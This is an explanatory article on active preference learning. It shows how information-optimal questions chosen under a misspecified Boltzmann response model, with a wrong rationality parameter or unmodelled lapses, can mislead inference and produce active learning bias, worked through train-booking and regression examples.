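# When information-optimal preference questions rest on a wrong model of how people answer

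## How are information-optimal questions chosen, and what do they assume about the answers?

In active preference learning, a computer program finds out what a person wants by asking questions, choosing each one based on the answers so far. Most often, the program shows two options and the person picks the better one. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) had people choose between possible robot movements to learn how each person wanted the robot to behave. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) asks clinicians to compare pairs of patient outcomes, and *VISTA* (2026) picks survey questions whose answers help adapt a language model to its user.

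People tire of questions, so the program should ask the ones it will learn most from. But it has to choose each question before it gets the answer. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) explain in *Optimal experimental design*, a survey of the branch of statistics behind these methods, that nobody can rank possible experiments without first specifying a statistical model that predicts their outcomes. When the experiment is a question to a person, that model describes how people answer.

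### Expected information gain

Take a travel-booking program that wants to know whether a customer cares more about speed or about money. Write θ for the customer's preferences, x for a question (a pair of trains, say) and y for the answer. The program starts from a *prior*, p(θ), which gives a probability to each possible set of preferences. It also needs a *response model*, p(y | θ, x): the probability of each answer to question x from a person with preferences θ. Statisticians call this the likelihood. Once the answer is in, Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the program's new belief:

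p(θ | y, x) = p(θ) · p(y | θ, x) / p(y | x)

The denominator, p(y | x), is the response model averaged over the prior, and it is also the program's forecast of the answer. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next question.

To say how much an answer has taught, the program needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is *entropy*, H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ), which comes out in bits. A fifty-fifty belief has an entropy of one bit and a certain belief has an entropy of zero. *Expected information gain*, or EIG, is the fall in entropy that the program expects from asking question x:

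EIG(x) = H(θ) − average over y of H(θ | y, x)

where the average weights each answer by its forecast probability p(y | x). The idea goes back to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley.

A short derivation turns this into something easier to compute. The fall in entropy equals the average of log₂ of p(θ | y, x) / p(θ), taken over preferences and answers together. By Bayes' rule that ratio is the same as p(y | θ, x) / p(y | x). The expression is now symmetric between preferences and answers, and information theorists know it as the mutual information between them: knowing the answer reduces uncertainty about the preferences exactly as much as knowing the preferences would reduce uncertainty about the answer. Splitting the logarithm gives

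EIG(x) = H(y | x) − average over θ of H(y | θ, x)

EIG is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues recommended this form in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) because preferences may have hundreds of dimensions, while a comparison has two possible answers. If the probability of picking A is p, the entropy of the answer is h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Finding the best whole set of questions in advance is computationally intractable in general, so programs greedily choose the question with the highest EIG at each step.

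Suppose the customer is either hurried or thrifty, with equal probability, and the program can offer a choice between a fast, expensive train and a slow, cheap one. Under the response model, a hurried customer picks the fast train with probability 0.88 and a thrifty one with probability 0.12. Averaged over the two types, the probability of picking the fast train is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each type's own answer has an entropy of h(0.88) = 0.53 bits, so the EIG is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. Calculating the EIG from the posterior necessarily gives the same figure, because after either answer the program assigns probability 0.88 to one type, and its uncertainty about the type drops from 1 bit to 0.53 bits.

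If the two trains instead differ by only a few minutes and a few pennies, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. The answer is as hard for the program to predict as before, but the customer is nearly as unsure which train to choose, so the EIG is only 0.007 bits. A choice between a fast, cheap train and a slow, expensive one has an EIG of zero, because both types would take the fast one and the answer can't be used to tell them apart.

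The subtraction matters because it steers EIG away from questions whose answers are mostly noise. Houlsby and colleagues discuss an older criterion, maximum entropy sampling, which in effect uses only the entropy of the averaged prediction. In classification tasks, it can keep asking about cases where the answer is inherently close to random, because it doesn't separate the program's uncertainty from noise in the answer. Bıyık and colleagues describe the two entropies in EIG as the robot's uncertainty about what the human will say and the human's own uncertainty when answering. The program can't observe the human's uncertainty, so it computes it from the response model. EIG therefore avoids noisy questions only as well as that model predicts which answers will be noisy.

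Some recent systems measure information about something other than θ. *VISTA* scores a survey question by how much its answer should reveal about the user's responses to a set of target items, and the treatment-effects method scores a comparison by how much it should reveal about a clinical quantity of interest. Both scores are still expectations under an assumed model of how people answer.

### Boltzmann-rational choice

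The probabilities 0.88 and 0.55 came out of thin air. In practice such numbers usually come from *Boltzmann-rational choice*. Each option has a utility u, a number for how much the person wants it, which the program computes from θ. The person then picks A over B with probability

P(A) = exp(β·u(A)) / (exp(β·u(A)) + exp(β·u(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(u(A) − u(B))))

so the odds of choosing A are the exponential of β times the utility difference. The *rationality parameter*, β, sets how closely choices follow utility. At β = 0 the person flips a coin; as β grows, the better option becomes a near-certainty. The booking example used β = 1. A utility gap of 2 between the fast and the slow train gives 0.88, and a gap of 0.2 gives 0.55.

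Other fields use the same formula under other names. In the Bradley–Terry model, which *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) presents as a popular way to rank things, each item has a positive strength π, and A beats B with probability π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). Setting π = exp(β·u) gives Boltzmann choice for pairs. Economists write it as a logit model, in which the logarithm of the odds is β·(u(A) − u(B)). *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives the same probability by adding an independent random error from the Gumbel distribution to each utility and having the person pick the higher total. The standard reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of answers, is also a binary logit, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out.

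The Boltzmann model is popular partly out of habit across psychology, economics and AI, and partly for better reasons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it from an agent that gets within some margin of the best available reward on average. Of all the choice distributions that meet this condition, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, so it adds the least further structure. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β. They also show that a program can use one formula to interpret many kinds of evidence, because somebody who demonstrates a task, pushes a robot's arm aside or switches the machine off has in each case chosen one option from a set, if only implicitly.

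This convenient formula assumes that only the gap in utility matters and that the chance of picking the worse option shrinks exponentially as the gap widens. Researchers also usually use the same β for every question. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the standard treatment of β as a fixed parameter for the overall noisiness of the feedback, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that leaving β out is the same as setting it to 1.

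Comparisons determine only the product of β and the utilities, so doubling every utility and halving β changes no prediction. A value of β can therefore be right or wrong only once something else sets the scale of the utilities. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), for example, caps the length of the vector of preference weights at 1. According to the survey, estimating β requires a calibration task with known rewards.

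### One response model, two uses

The program uses the response model both to choose a question and to update on the answer, so an error in the model affects both steps.

If the program in the train example assumes β = 3 for a customer whose true β is 1, it expects a hurried customer to pick the fast train 99.75% of the time, and the question's EIG rises from 0.47 to 0.98 bits. In fact, a hurried customer with β = 1 picks the slow train 12% of the time. When that happens, the program updates to odds of about 400 to 1 that the customer is thrifty, whereas the correct β would give 7 to 1. The program is also less likely to check this conclusion, because asking a similar question next has an EIG of 0.02 bits under the assumed model, compared with 0.21 under the correct one. A wrong β can also change which of the possible questions has the highest EIG.

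Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, trace the fragility to the EIG formula, which uses the response model both to predict the answers and to simulate the posterior that follows each one. EIG measures a question's value accurately if real answers come from the assumed model, but otherwise it may favour questions that look highly informative and turn out not to be.

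Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested separately how β affects the choice of request and the interpretation of the response. They simulated a program that learned what a person wanted a robot to do in a small grid world, and that could request a demonstration, a comparison or an emergency stop. They ran four versions of the program, using either the correct β or a default value for each of the two steps. In one setting, the simulated people compared reliably (β = 10) but demonstrated badly (β = 0.1), and the correct β was particularly important for choosing the request. In another, the default overstated every β and demonstrations were the most reliable kind of feedback, and the β used for interpretation had a significant effect. A wrong β can therefore affect learning through both question selection and inference.

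### Ways for the model to be wrong

A model of the person can be wrong in several ways, and a remedy for one fault may not help with another. The table sorts these faults, using the booking program as the example.

| Kind of error | Example | Error of the response model? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong noise level | The program assumes β = 3; the customer's choices fit β = 1 | Yes |
| Wrong noise shape: lapses | The customer taps at random on one question in ten, however lopsided the choice | Yes |
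| Wrong noise shape: difficulty | Routes with five changes cause more slips than direct trains with the same utility gap | Yes |
| Wrong form of utility | The program subtracts utility for every minute; the customer only cares about arriving by nine | Yes |
| Missing features | The customer avoids night trains; the program knows only price and duration | Yes |
| Changing preferences | The customer was in a hurry in March and is not in July | Yes, if the program pools the answers |
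| Wrong prior | The program starts out 95% sure that customers are thrifty; most are hurried | No |

A wrong form of utility or a missing feature causes errors in the step from θ to the utilities, while wrong assumptions about noise cause errors in the step from the utilities to the answer. Both steps are part of p(y | θ, x), so all of these are errors in the response model itself.

Researchers have proposed richer noise models for some of these cases. The feedback survey describes one in which people follow the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and otherwise answer at random, and another in which β varies with the question. Neither would help with a cycle, where a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no single set of utilities can reproduce one, whatever the value of β. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces such cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons.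 It also discusses pooling answers from people who want different things, which breaks the assumption of one utility function too.

Even when a program has the right list of features, problems can arise if people overlook some of them. Merker and colleagues consider, for example, a user who teaches a robot to carry coffee and pays little attention to how close it comes to a bystander. Their response model gives each feature its own β, which is zero when the person ignores that feature on that question.

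Even when preferences drift, the formula may describe each answer well on the day the person gives it. The error comes from assuming that θ stays the same across all of them. Stanford's *Action*, a chapter in a textbook on learning from human preferences, warns that preferences drift in practice and suggests giving old answers less weight.

Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2024) show in *Knowing what to know* that the prior, too, affects both which questions are chosen and what is inferred from the answers. But enough informative answers will normally correct a wrong prior if the response model is right and the prior gives the true preferences some probability. More answers do not correct a wrong response model, and can make the program more confident in a wrong conclusion.

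### What there is to find when the model is wrong

A response model is *misspecified* when no setting of its free parameters reproduces how people answer. For example, a model that fixes β at 3 is misspecified for a customer whose β is 1. Estimating β avoids that problem, but it can't account for lapses, because no value of β produces a constant rate of random answers. It also can't account for some systematic biases. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who gave too little weight to later rewards, and no positive β matched their behaviour.

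A misspecified model has no true parameter value to recover, only a best approximation, which depends on the questions the model has to fit. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) defines the *target distribution* as the distribution of questions or choices on which someone will eventually use the learned preferences. For the booking program, this is the distribution of journeys its customers actually make. The *best-fitting parameter* is the value whose predictions come closest to the true answers on average over that distribution. A common measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average difference between an answer's log-probability under the true process and its log-probability under the model.

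If a customer has lapses, the fitted β depends on which questions are asked. Suppose the customer chooses at random on one question in ten and follows Boltzmann choice with β = 2 on the rest, while the program fits a plain Boltzmann model with known utilities. Without the lapses, the best-fitting β would be 2 whatever the questions. With them, the customer picks the better train 71% of the time on close calls, where the utility gap is 0.5, and the best-fitting β is 1.77. On lopsided choices, where the gap is 3, the customer picks the better train 95% of the time instead of 99.8%, and the best-fitting β falls to 0.97.

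*Random questioning* means drawing questions from the target distribution without regard to earlier answers. It is the natural baseline for an adaptive method because, under standard conditions and with enough answers, it converges to the parameter that best fits the choices that matter, even when the model is misspecified. This may well be slow, and adaptive questioning is meant to be faster because it concentrates on the questions with the highest EIG. Those questions usually depart from the target distribution, which under a misspecified model can cause a lasting extra error called active learning bias.

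## How does a wrong noise model lead to uninformative questions?

If the program assumes the wrong amount of noise in people's answers, even its first question can be a poor one, and the answer can leave its estimate of their preferences further from the truth than before.

The booking program again has a customer who is equally likely to be hurried or thrifty, but this time it can ask one of two questions. Question N is a near-tie, offering a slightly faster train for slightly more money. The utility gap in favour of the faster train is +0.5 for a hurried customer and −0.5 for a thrifty one. Question F puts the options far apart, with a much faster train at a much higher fare. The gap is then +3 for a hurried customer and 0 for a thrifty one, because for the thrifty customer the higher fare exactly cancels the time saved.

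### Asking the wrong question

Suppose the program assumes β = 10. For question N, it predicts that a hurried customer will pick the faster train 99.3% of the time, since 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × 0.5)) = 0.993, and that a thrifty customer will pick it 0.7% of the time. These predictions average to 50%, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Given the customer's type, the entropy is only 0.06 bits, so the EIG of N is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 bits.

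In question F, the program predicts that a hurried customer will almost always take the fast train and that a thrifty one will choose either train with equal probability. Averaged over the two types, the predicted chance of choosing the fast train is 75%, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. The entropies for the individual types are 0 and 1 bits, an average of 0.5, so the EIG is 0.31 bits. The program therefore asks question N instead.

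Suppose the customer's true β is 1. In question N, a hurried customer picks the faster train 62% of the time and a thrifty one 38% of the time. Both choices are close to random, so a correct model would give N an EIG of only 0.04 bits. In question F, the figures are 95% and 50%, and the EIG is 0.21 bits, nearly five times as high, yet the program asked N. A much smaller error in β would also have led it to choose N, because N's EIG overtakes F's once the assumed β reaches about 3.

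### Misreading the answer

The program then uses the same wrong β to update on the answer. If the customer picks the faster train in question N, the program raises its probability that the customer is hurried from 0.5 to 0.993, when it should raise it only to 0.62.

EIG can't reveal this mistake, because it averages over answers that the assumed model generates. *Realised information gain* is the average change in the log-probability given to the true preferences, with answers drawn from the person's real behaviour:

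realised gain(x) = average over θ and y of log₂( q(θ | y, x) / p(θ) )

Here θ is drawn from the prior, y is drawn from the true distribution of answers for a person with preferences θ, and q is the posterior that the program computes with its assumed model. If that model is right, realised gain equals EIG. Abdulsamad and colleagues use the same logarithmic score to define the value of an experiment, but they assume that the experimenter draws the best possible inference from each outcome. Realised gain instead scores the inference that the program actually draws.

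For question N, 62% of answers point to the customer's true type and raise the program's probability for that type from 0.5 to 0.993, a gain of 0.99 bits. The other 38% lower it to 0.007, a loss of 6.22 bits. The average realised gain is therefore −1.73 bits, compared with an expected gain of +0.94 bits. Question F would have had a realised gain of −0.68 bits.

Realised gain can be split to separate the harm of asking an uninformative question from the harm of misreading the answer. It equals the EIG that a correct model would give the question, minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct posterior and the program's. This is 0.04 − 1.78 for N and 0.21 − 0.89 for F. F would have been more informative and its answer less badly misread, but the loss from misreading would still have exceeded the information gained from the answer.

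A negative realised gain means the program would have done better to keep its prior and ask nothing. This can happen outside toy examples too. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various kinds of irrationality and a robot that interpreted them all as noisily rational. In some cases the robot's inferences were so poor that it could have done better by keeping its prior. Getting just the type of irrationality right led to significantly better results.

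The table gives the figures for several combinations of assumed and true β, all in bits.

| Assumed β | True β | EIG of N | EIG of F | Program asks | Realised gain of N | Realised gain of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.31 | N | −1.73 | −0.68 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.315 | 0.310 | N | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.21 | F | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.21 | F | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.31 | N | 0.94 | 0.31 |

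### Assuming too little noise and assuming too much

In the fourth row, the program makes the opposite error, assuming β = 1 for a customer whose true β is 10. It asks F, which is again the wrong question, since a correct model would get 0.94 bits from N. The realised gain is still positive at 0.28 bits, but the program learns slowly, stays too unsure and needs more questions than it should.

The asymmetry comes from the logarithm. When the program starts at fifty-fifty, an answer that points to the truth can add at most 1 bit, because a probability can't exceed 1, but an answer that points away from the truth can lose any number of bits. The loss grows roughly in proportion to the assumed β times the utility gap. For question N and a true β of 1, the realised gain turns negative once the assumed β passes about 2. The gain is positive for every assumed β between zero and the true value.

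Ghosal and colleagues prove related results for Boltzmann choice in general. If a person always picks the best option, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the program assumes, so a low β doesn't rule it out. If the person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In their simulations, overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it, and they advise erring on the low side without a good estimate. They also ran a study in which seven people gave demonstrations and answered comparisons. Demonstrations were hard to give because the controls were slippery, and learning from them worked better with a β fitted to each person's other data than with the default of 1. Fitting β mattered less for comparisons because they were easy and people answered them almost perfectly.

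Setting β too low can also lead to worse requests, though, as in one of the simulations described earlier, where the default of 1 understated how reliable people's comparisons were. Sloman and colleagues found a similar trade-off. When they made a misspecified model assume more noise, active learning bias shrank, but they warn that the same change weakens the conclusions one can draw from a limited number of answers. They then reran their regression simulations using the model that assumed more noise but the questions chosen by the one that assumed less, and the bias shrank by nearly as much. So in that setting, almost all of the benefit came from more cautious predictions rather than better questions.

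More answers sometimes correct the errors caused by an overstated β. If the program keeps asking variants of question N, each answer moves the log-odds up or down by the same amount. The customer gives the right answer 62% of the time, so right answers eventually outnumber wrong ones and the program ends up with the right type, although it is far too confident along the way.

With question F, more answers can make the program's estimate worse. Suppose the customer is hurried, with a true β of 1, and the program assumes β = 10. Each time the customer takes the fast train, the program doubles its odds that they are hurried. But about one time in 21, they take the slow train. Under the assumed model, a hurried customer almost never does this, so the program cuts the odds by a factor of about 5 trillion. The twenty or so fast-train answers for each slow one raise the odds by a factor of only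 about a million. The longer the program asks F, the higher the probability it assigns to a hurried customer being thrifty. In this example, any assumed β above about 5 has that effect.

### Lapses

A customer can also take the wrong train because they weren't looking. An answer given without regard to the options is called a *lapse*. Lapses are just as likely when one option is much better as when the two are nearly equal, whereas under Boltzmann choice, mistakes are very rare when one option is much better.

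Suppose the program uses the correct β, 10, but the customer taps at random on one question in ten. A hurried customer then takes the slow train in question F 5% of the time, compared with 50% for a thrifty one. That choice therefore favors thrifty by 10 to 1 under a model that allows for lapses, but by 5 trillion to 1 under a model that doesn't. Under the second model, it would take six answers in a row to question N, all pointing to a hurried customer, to make hurried more likely than thrifty. But a program this certain computes an EIG of nearly zero for every question, so it has no basis for choosing N over any other question.

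Lapses also change which questions are harmful. With a one-in-ten lapse rate and the correct β of 10, the realised gain is 0.59 bits for question N and −0.73 bits for question F. The model already allows a small chance of a wrong answer to N, which is a near-tie, but almost none to F, which is lopsided, so lapses on F do more damage. When β was overstated at 10 instead of 1, N was the worse of the two. A designer who knows only that people are noisier than the model assumes therefore can't tell which questions to avoid.

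The same thing happens when the answers come from instruments. In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) simulated a search for two objects that emit a signal, in which a program chose where to take each reading. With an accurate model, maximising EIG put the readings close around both objects. When some readings could be corrupted and the model did not account for this, the same method explored badly and failed to locate both objects.

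### Why low assumed noise leads to near-ties

Question N scored well because the program assumed so little noise that a small utility gap looked as good as a large one. As the assumed β grows, the model predicts that people will pick the better option almost every time, however small the gap. The second term in EIG, the average entropy of each type's own answer, then goes to zero for every question except exact ties. This leaves only the entropy of the averaged prediction, which depends on how evenly the question splits the hypotheses. In effect, the program is using maximum entropy sampling, the older criterion that Houlsby and colleagues criticised for favouring noisy cases.

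The problem tends to get worse as the program learns. Early on, its hypotheses about the person's preferences differ widely, so a question can split them evenly and the person will still clearly prefer one option, whichever hypothesis is true. Later, the remaining hypotheses are all similar, and a question that splits them evenly will probably leave the person nearly indifferent under any of them, unless the program can offer very different options.

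A realistic β partly counteracts this. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) note that a common model with a constant noise parameter favours pairs of items that are far apart, because it predicts the most reliable answers for those pairs. Raising the assumed β removes that preference wherever even small gaps give a near-certain answer. Nadagouda and colleagues also argue that pairs can be too far apart, because people struggle to compare items that have little in common. They propose a response model in which the noise depends on how far each item is from the person's ideal. Under this model, the most informative pairs are neither nearly identical nor entirely dissimilar.

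The assumed noise can also change which kind of request looks best. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, demonstrations had the highest EIG when people were highly rational, and comparisons had the highest EIG when people were less rational, even though β was the same for both kinds of feedback. Many of the huge number of possible demonstrations reveal little about the reward, and a noisy person often gives one of those. A comparison has only two options, and the program can choose both to be informative. A program that overestimates people's consistency will therefore ask for demonstrations when it should offer comparisons.

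### How consistent are people on close calls?

The argument so far depends on real people answering inconsistently when two options are nearly tied. Researchers can test this by asking the same people the same question several times.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. On controversial pairs, participants departed from their usual answer around 10 to 18% of the time.

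In the larger of the two studies, with 52 participants in the analysis, people gave their usual answer 86 to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs of patients and at least 99% of the time on three pairs that almost everyone agreed about. How close the two patients were in priority helped explain this difference. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and computed a priority score for each patient. On the controversial pairs, consistency rose with the gap between the two scores, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The number of features that differed did not explain the lower consistency on the controversial pairs, because one of the agreed pairs also differed in five features and people were still 99% consistent on it.

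Haste doesn't seem to have been the cause either. On each controversial pair, participants took longer on average to give answers that went against their usual choice than answers that agreed with it. On one pair, the averages were 13.7 seconds and 9.1 seconds.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and did so more on pairs that were difficult according to the estimated weights. The earlier study had estimated people's weights partly from the repeated answers. Someone who keeps changing their mind about a pair tends to look nearly indifferent to it in such an estimate, so the method itself produced some of the correlation. The larger study avoided this problem by estimating the weights from other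 comparisons. It also found that people whose choices drew on more features were less consistent, even after allowing for difficulty, which a single β for everyone can't capture.

All of this is consistent with Boltzmann choice, which predicts more inconsistency as the utility gap shrinks, but it also shows how large the inconsistency can be. Someone who gives the same answer 86% of the time behaves as though β times the utility gap were about 1.8. In question N, the program with β = 10 put that product at 5, which implies one wrong answer in 150, whereas a pair like the controversial ones would produce about one in seven.

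The easy pairs indicate roughly how common lapses are. People who tapped at random on 2% of questions would depart from their usual answer about 1% of the time, so the lapse rate in this study was probably no higher than that. But the researchers had already discarded every session where a participant failed an attention check. A booking website can't count on its customers being this careful, and a model that allows no lapses fails badly even when lapses are rare.

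Adaptive questioning can still outperform random questioning when people answer close calls noisily. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people who made most of their mistakes on near-ties. A Bayesian method that chose questions by their mutual information with the preferences (EIG) learned more accurately than random questioning, even when the noise was high. A simpler method, which always asked the question closest to a tie under its current estimate, also did better than random questioning when there was little noise, but it lost most of that advantage as the noise grew. Unlike EIG, the simpler method doesn't lower a question's score when the answer is likely to be noisy.

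### The debate over near-ties in market research

Market researchers were debating near-tie questions well before the recent work on AI. In *conjoint analysis*, they estimate how much people value each feature of a product by asking them to judge whole products that differ in several features. One popular version, adaptive conjoint analysis, showed each respondent pairs of products that were as close as possible in estimated utility, a practice called *utility balance*. Its supporters suggested that difficult comparisons reveal more, hold people's interest, and lead people to take longer and so make fewer mistakes.

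Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, found little support for this when people rate how strongly they prefer one product to another. In data on laptop bags, the estimated response error was 16% larger for the 80 people who answered adaptive near-tie questions than for the 88 who answered a fixed set. The kidney studies also give some reason to doubt that extra time makes answers more reliable, since people in them spent longest on the answers they failed to repeat.

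Near-ties had two further drawbacks with ratings. First, they were less efficient, by 26.5% in a simulation, because a set of exact ties can't show how large the feature values are. Doubling all the values would still leave every pair tied. Second, they introduced a bias. The program picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap, and a gap can look small partly because of errors in earlier answers, so the true gap is larger on average than the estimate. When Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 respondents with known preferences, a feature worth 10 was estimated at 11.8 and a feature worth 100 at 111.6, so the small values were inflated proportionally more. When they kept the same questions but drew new response errors, the bias was no longer significant.

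*Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* disputes how much this matters. It appeals to the likelihood principle, which says that the likelihood function contains everything the data reveal about the parameters. A program chooses its next question from earlier answers it already has, so the choice adds no evidence about what the person wants. The choice therefore cancels out of Bayes' rule, and an analyst can ignore how the program chose the questions. This is a good defence of Bayesian updating on adaptively chosen questions, but it assumes the likelihood is correct. In the train example, the program could ignore why it had asked question N and still move to 0.993 when it should have moved to 0.62.

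The case for near-ties is stronger when people choose one of the two products, as they do in most preference learning for AI. The probability of choosing A changes fastest with utility when the options are close, so the answer to a near-tie can be very sensitive to what the person values. Hauser and Toubia cite earlier work in which making choice questions more balanced improved their efficiency by 33%, and they found no relative bias in one adaptive method for choosing such questions. They also prove that the most efficient questions for choices between two options become more balanced as people's answers become more accurate. A program that overestimates β will therefore ask questions closer to a tie than the person's real accuracy justifies.

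## Why can adaptive questioning end further from the truth than random questioning?

Asking more questions usually corrects a program's mistaken estimate of a customer's preferences if the response model is right. When the model is misspecified, more answers only move the estimate closer to whichever version of the model best fits the answers to the questions the program has been asking. An adaptive program and a random one ask different questions, so their estimates can converge to different values, and further answers won't remove the difference.

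### The best fit depends on the questions

Write D(x, θ) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution of answers to question x and the distribution that the response model predicts for preferences θ. It is zero if the two match. Under standard conditions, as answers accumulate, the posterior concentrates on

θ*(q) = the θ that minimises Σ q(x) · D(x, θ)

where q(x) is the share of the program's questions that were question x.

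If the response model is right, the true preferences make D zero for every question, so they minimise the sum whatever the shares are. The program can then ask any questions that tell the possible preferences apart. If the model is misspecified, every θ mispredicts the answers to some questions, and the shares determine which errors count most. Random questioning takes its shares from the target distribution, so it ends at the parameter that fits that distribution best. Adaptive questioning ends at the parameter that best fits its own questions, and that parameter may predict the customer's real choices less well.

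For the customer with lapses described earlier, the best-fitting β was 1.77 on close calls and 0.97 on lopsided choices. A program that asks only one kind of question fits those answers perfectly but mispredicts the other kind. If it asks only about close calls, it will predict that the customer picks the worse train about 0.5% of the time on lopsided choices, but the real figure is 5%. If it asks only about lopsided choices, it will predict that the customer picks the better train 62% of the time on close calls, instead of 71%.

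Statisticians have known about this problem for decades. Sloman and colleagues credit a 1959 paper by George Box and Norman Draper, among others, with showing that a design optimised for a linear regression model biases the estimates when the model is wrong. According to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023), Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 that fitting a misspecified model, such as a linear function for a quadratic truth, calls for a correction when the training and target inputs have different distributions.

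Bach, in *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models* (2006), analysed a family of models that includes logistic regression, which has the same form as Boltzmann choice between two options. Sampling from anything other than the target distribution can introduce a bias that doesn't vanish as the data grow. Bach gives two exceptions, which are when the model is correct and when the program weights each answer by the question's target probability divided by the probability that the program asked it. This weighting restores the right shares in the sum above, although very uneven weights make the estimate noisy. It also requires the program to have had some chance of asking every question that matters. A program that always asks the question with the highest EIG has no chance of asking any other, so it has no answers to the other questions to reweight.

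### A straight line and a parabola

In a case simple enough to solve exactly, the booking program asks a customer to rate how annoying a delay of x hours would be, for x between 0 and 1. The true annoyance is y = x², so short delays hardly matter. The program assumes a straight line, y = a + bx, and estimates a and b from ratings that scatter around the true values with standard deviation σ. The delays the customer will actually face are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

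With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the EIG of asking about x is ½ log(1 + v(x)/σ²), where v(x) is the program's current variance for the height of the line at x. The program therefore asks where v(x) is largest, which for a straight line is always at one of the two ends. Dividing the questions equally between the ends gives the *D-optimal* design, which minimizes the joint uncertainty about a and b. It estimates the slope with a third of the variance of evenly spread questions.

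The true annoyance is 0 at one end and 1 at the other, so the program fits the line y = x. Its mean squared error over the delays that matter is the average of (x − x²)², which is 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 = 1/30.

Evenly spread questions lead to the least-squares line for the whole range. Its slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x, which is (1/12) / (1/12) = 1. Its intercept is the average of x² minus the average of x, which is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The average squared error of this line, y = x − 1/6, is 1/30 − 1/36 = 1/180, a sixth of the error from asking at the ends.

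| | Questions at the two ends | Questions spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted line | y = x | y = x − 1/6 |
| Predicted annoyance of a half-hour delay (truth 0.25) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Long-run mean squared error | 1/30 | 1/180 |
| Extra error from noise after n answers | 4σ² / (3n) | 2σ² / n |

More answers shrink only the last row, but they also make the program more confident. If σ is 1, then after 100 answers at the ends, the program estimates the annoyance of a half-hour delay at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the truth is 2.5 standard deviations away. After 10,000 answers, it is 25 standard deviations away. Evenly spread questions lead to the best line available, but they don't prevent this overconfidence. The program would still be about 8 standard deviations from the truth after 10,000 answers.

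The noise row is smaller for questions at the ends, so asking there is better at first. The totals are equal when 1/30 + 4σ²/(3n) = 1/180 + 2σ²/n, which gives n = 24σ². With σ = 1, the information-optimal questions do better for about the first 24 answers and worse after that.

### Active learning bias in simulations

Sloman and colleagues studied the same kind of mismatch in simulations. They drew 1,000 parabolas at random over a range from 0 to 100, with a noise standard deviation of 100. For each parabola, they compared a program that chose 100 questions to maximise EIG with one that chose 100 at random. They gave the programs a straight-line, quadratic or cubic model. They measured *loss*, the negative log-probability that the trained model gave to 100 fresh observations from the target distribution.

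Their measure of active learning bias compares this loss with that of the best-fitting parameter:

active learning bias = (expected loss after adaptive questioning / expected loss of the best-fitting parameter) − 1

With squared error as the loss, the delay example above would have a bias of 6 − 1 = 5 in the long run.

The bias appeared only when the model was misspecified. With the quadratic and cubic models, both kinds of questioning converged on the lowest achievable loss, and adaptive questioning got there sooner. The cubic model is more complicated than it needs to be, but it contains the truth as a special case, so it isn't misspecified. With the straight-line model, adaptive questioning ended with a higher loss than random questioning. The paper reports similar results for simulated choices between gambles.

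The bias also grew with the degree of misspecification, both when a straight line had to fit a parabola and when a quadratic had to fit a cubic. The degree of misspecification here is the average of D(x, θ) over the target distribution, where θ is the best-fitting parameter. When the model has the right amount of noise but the wrong shape, this is the average squared gap between the true and fitted curves, divided by 2σ².

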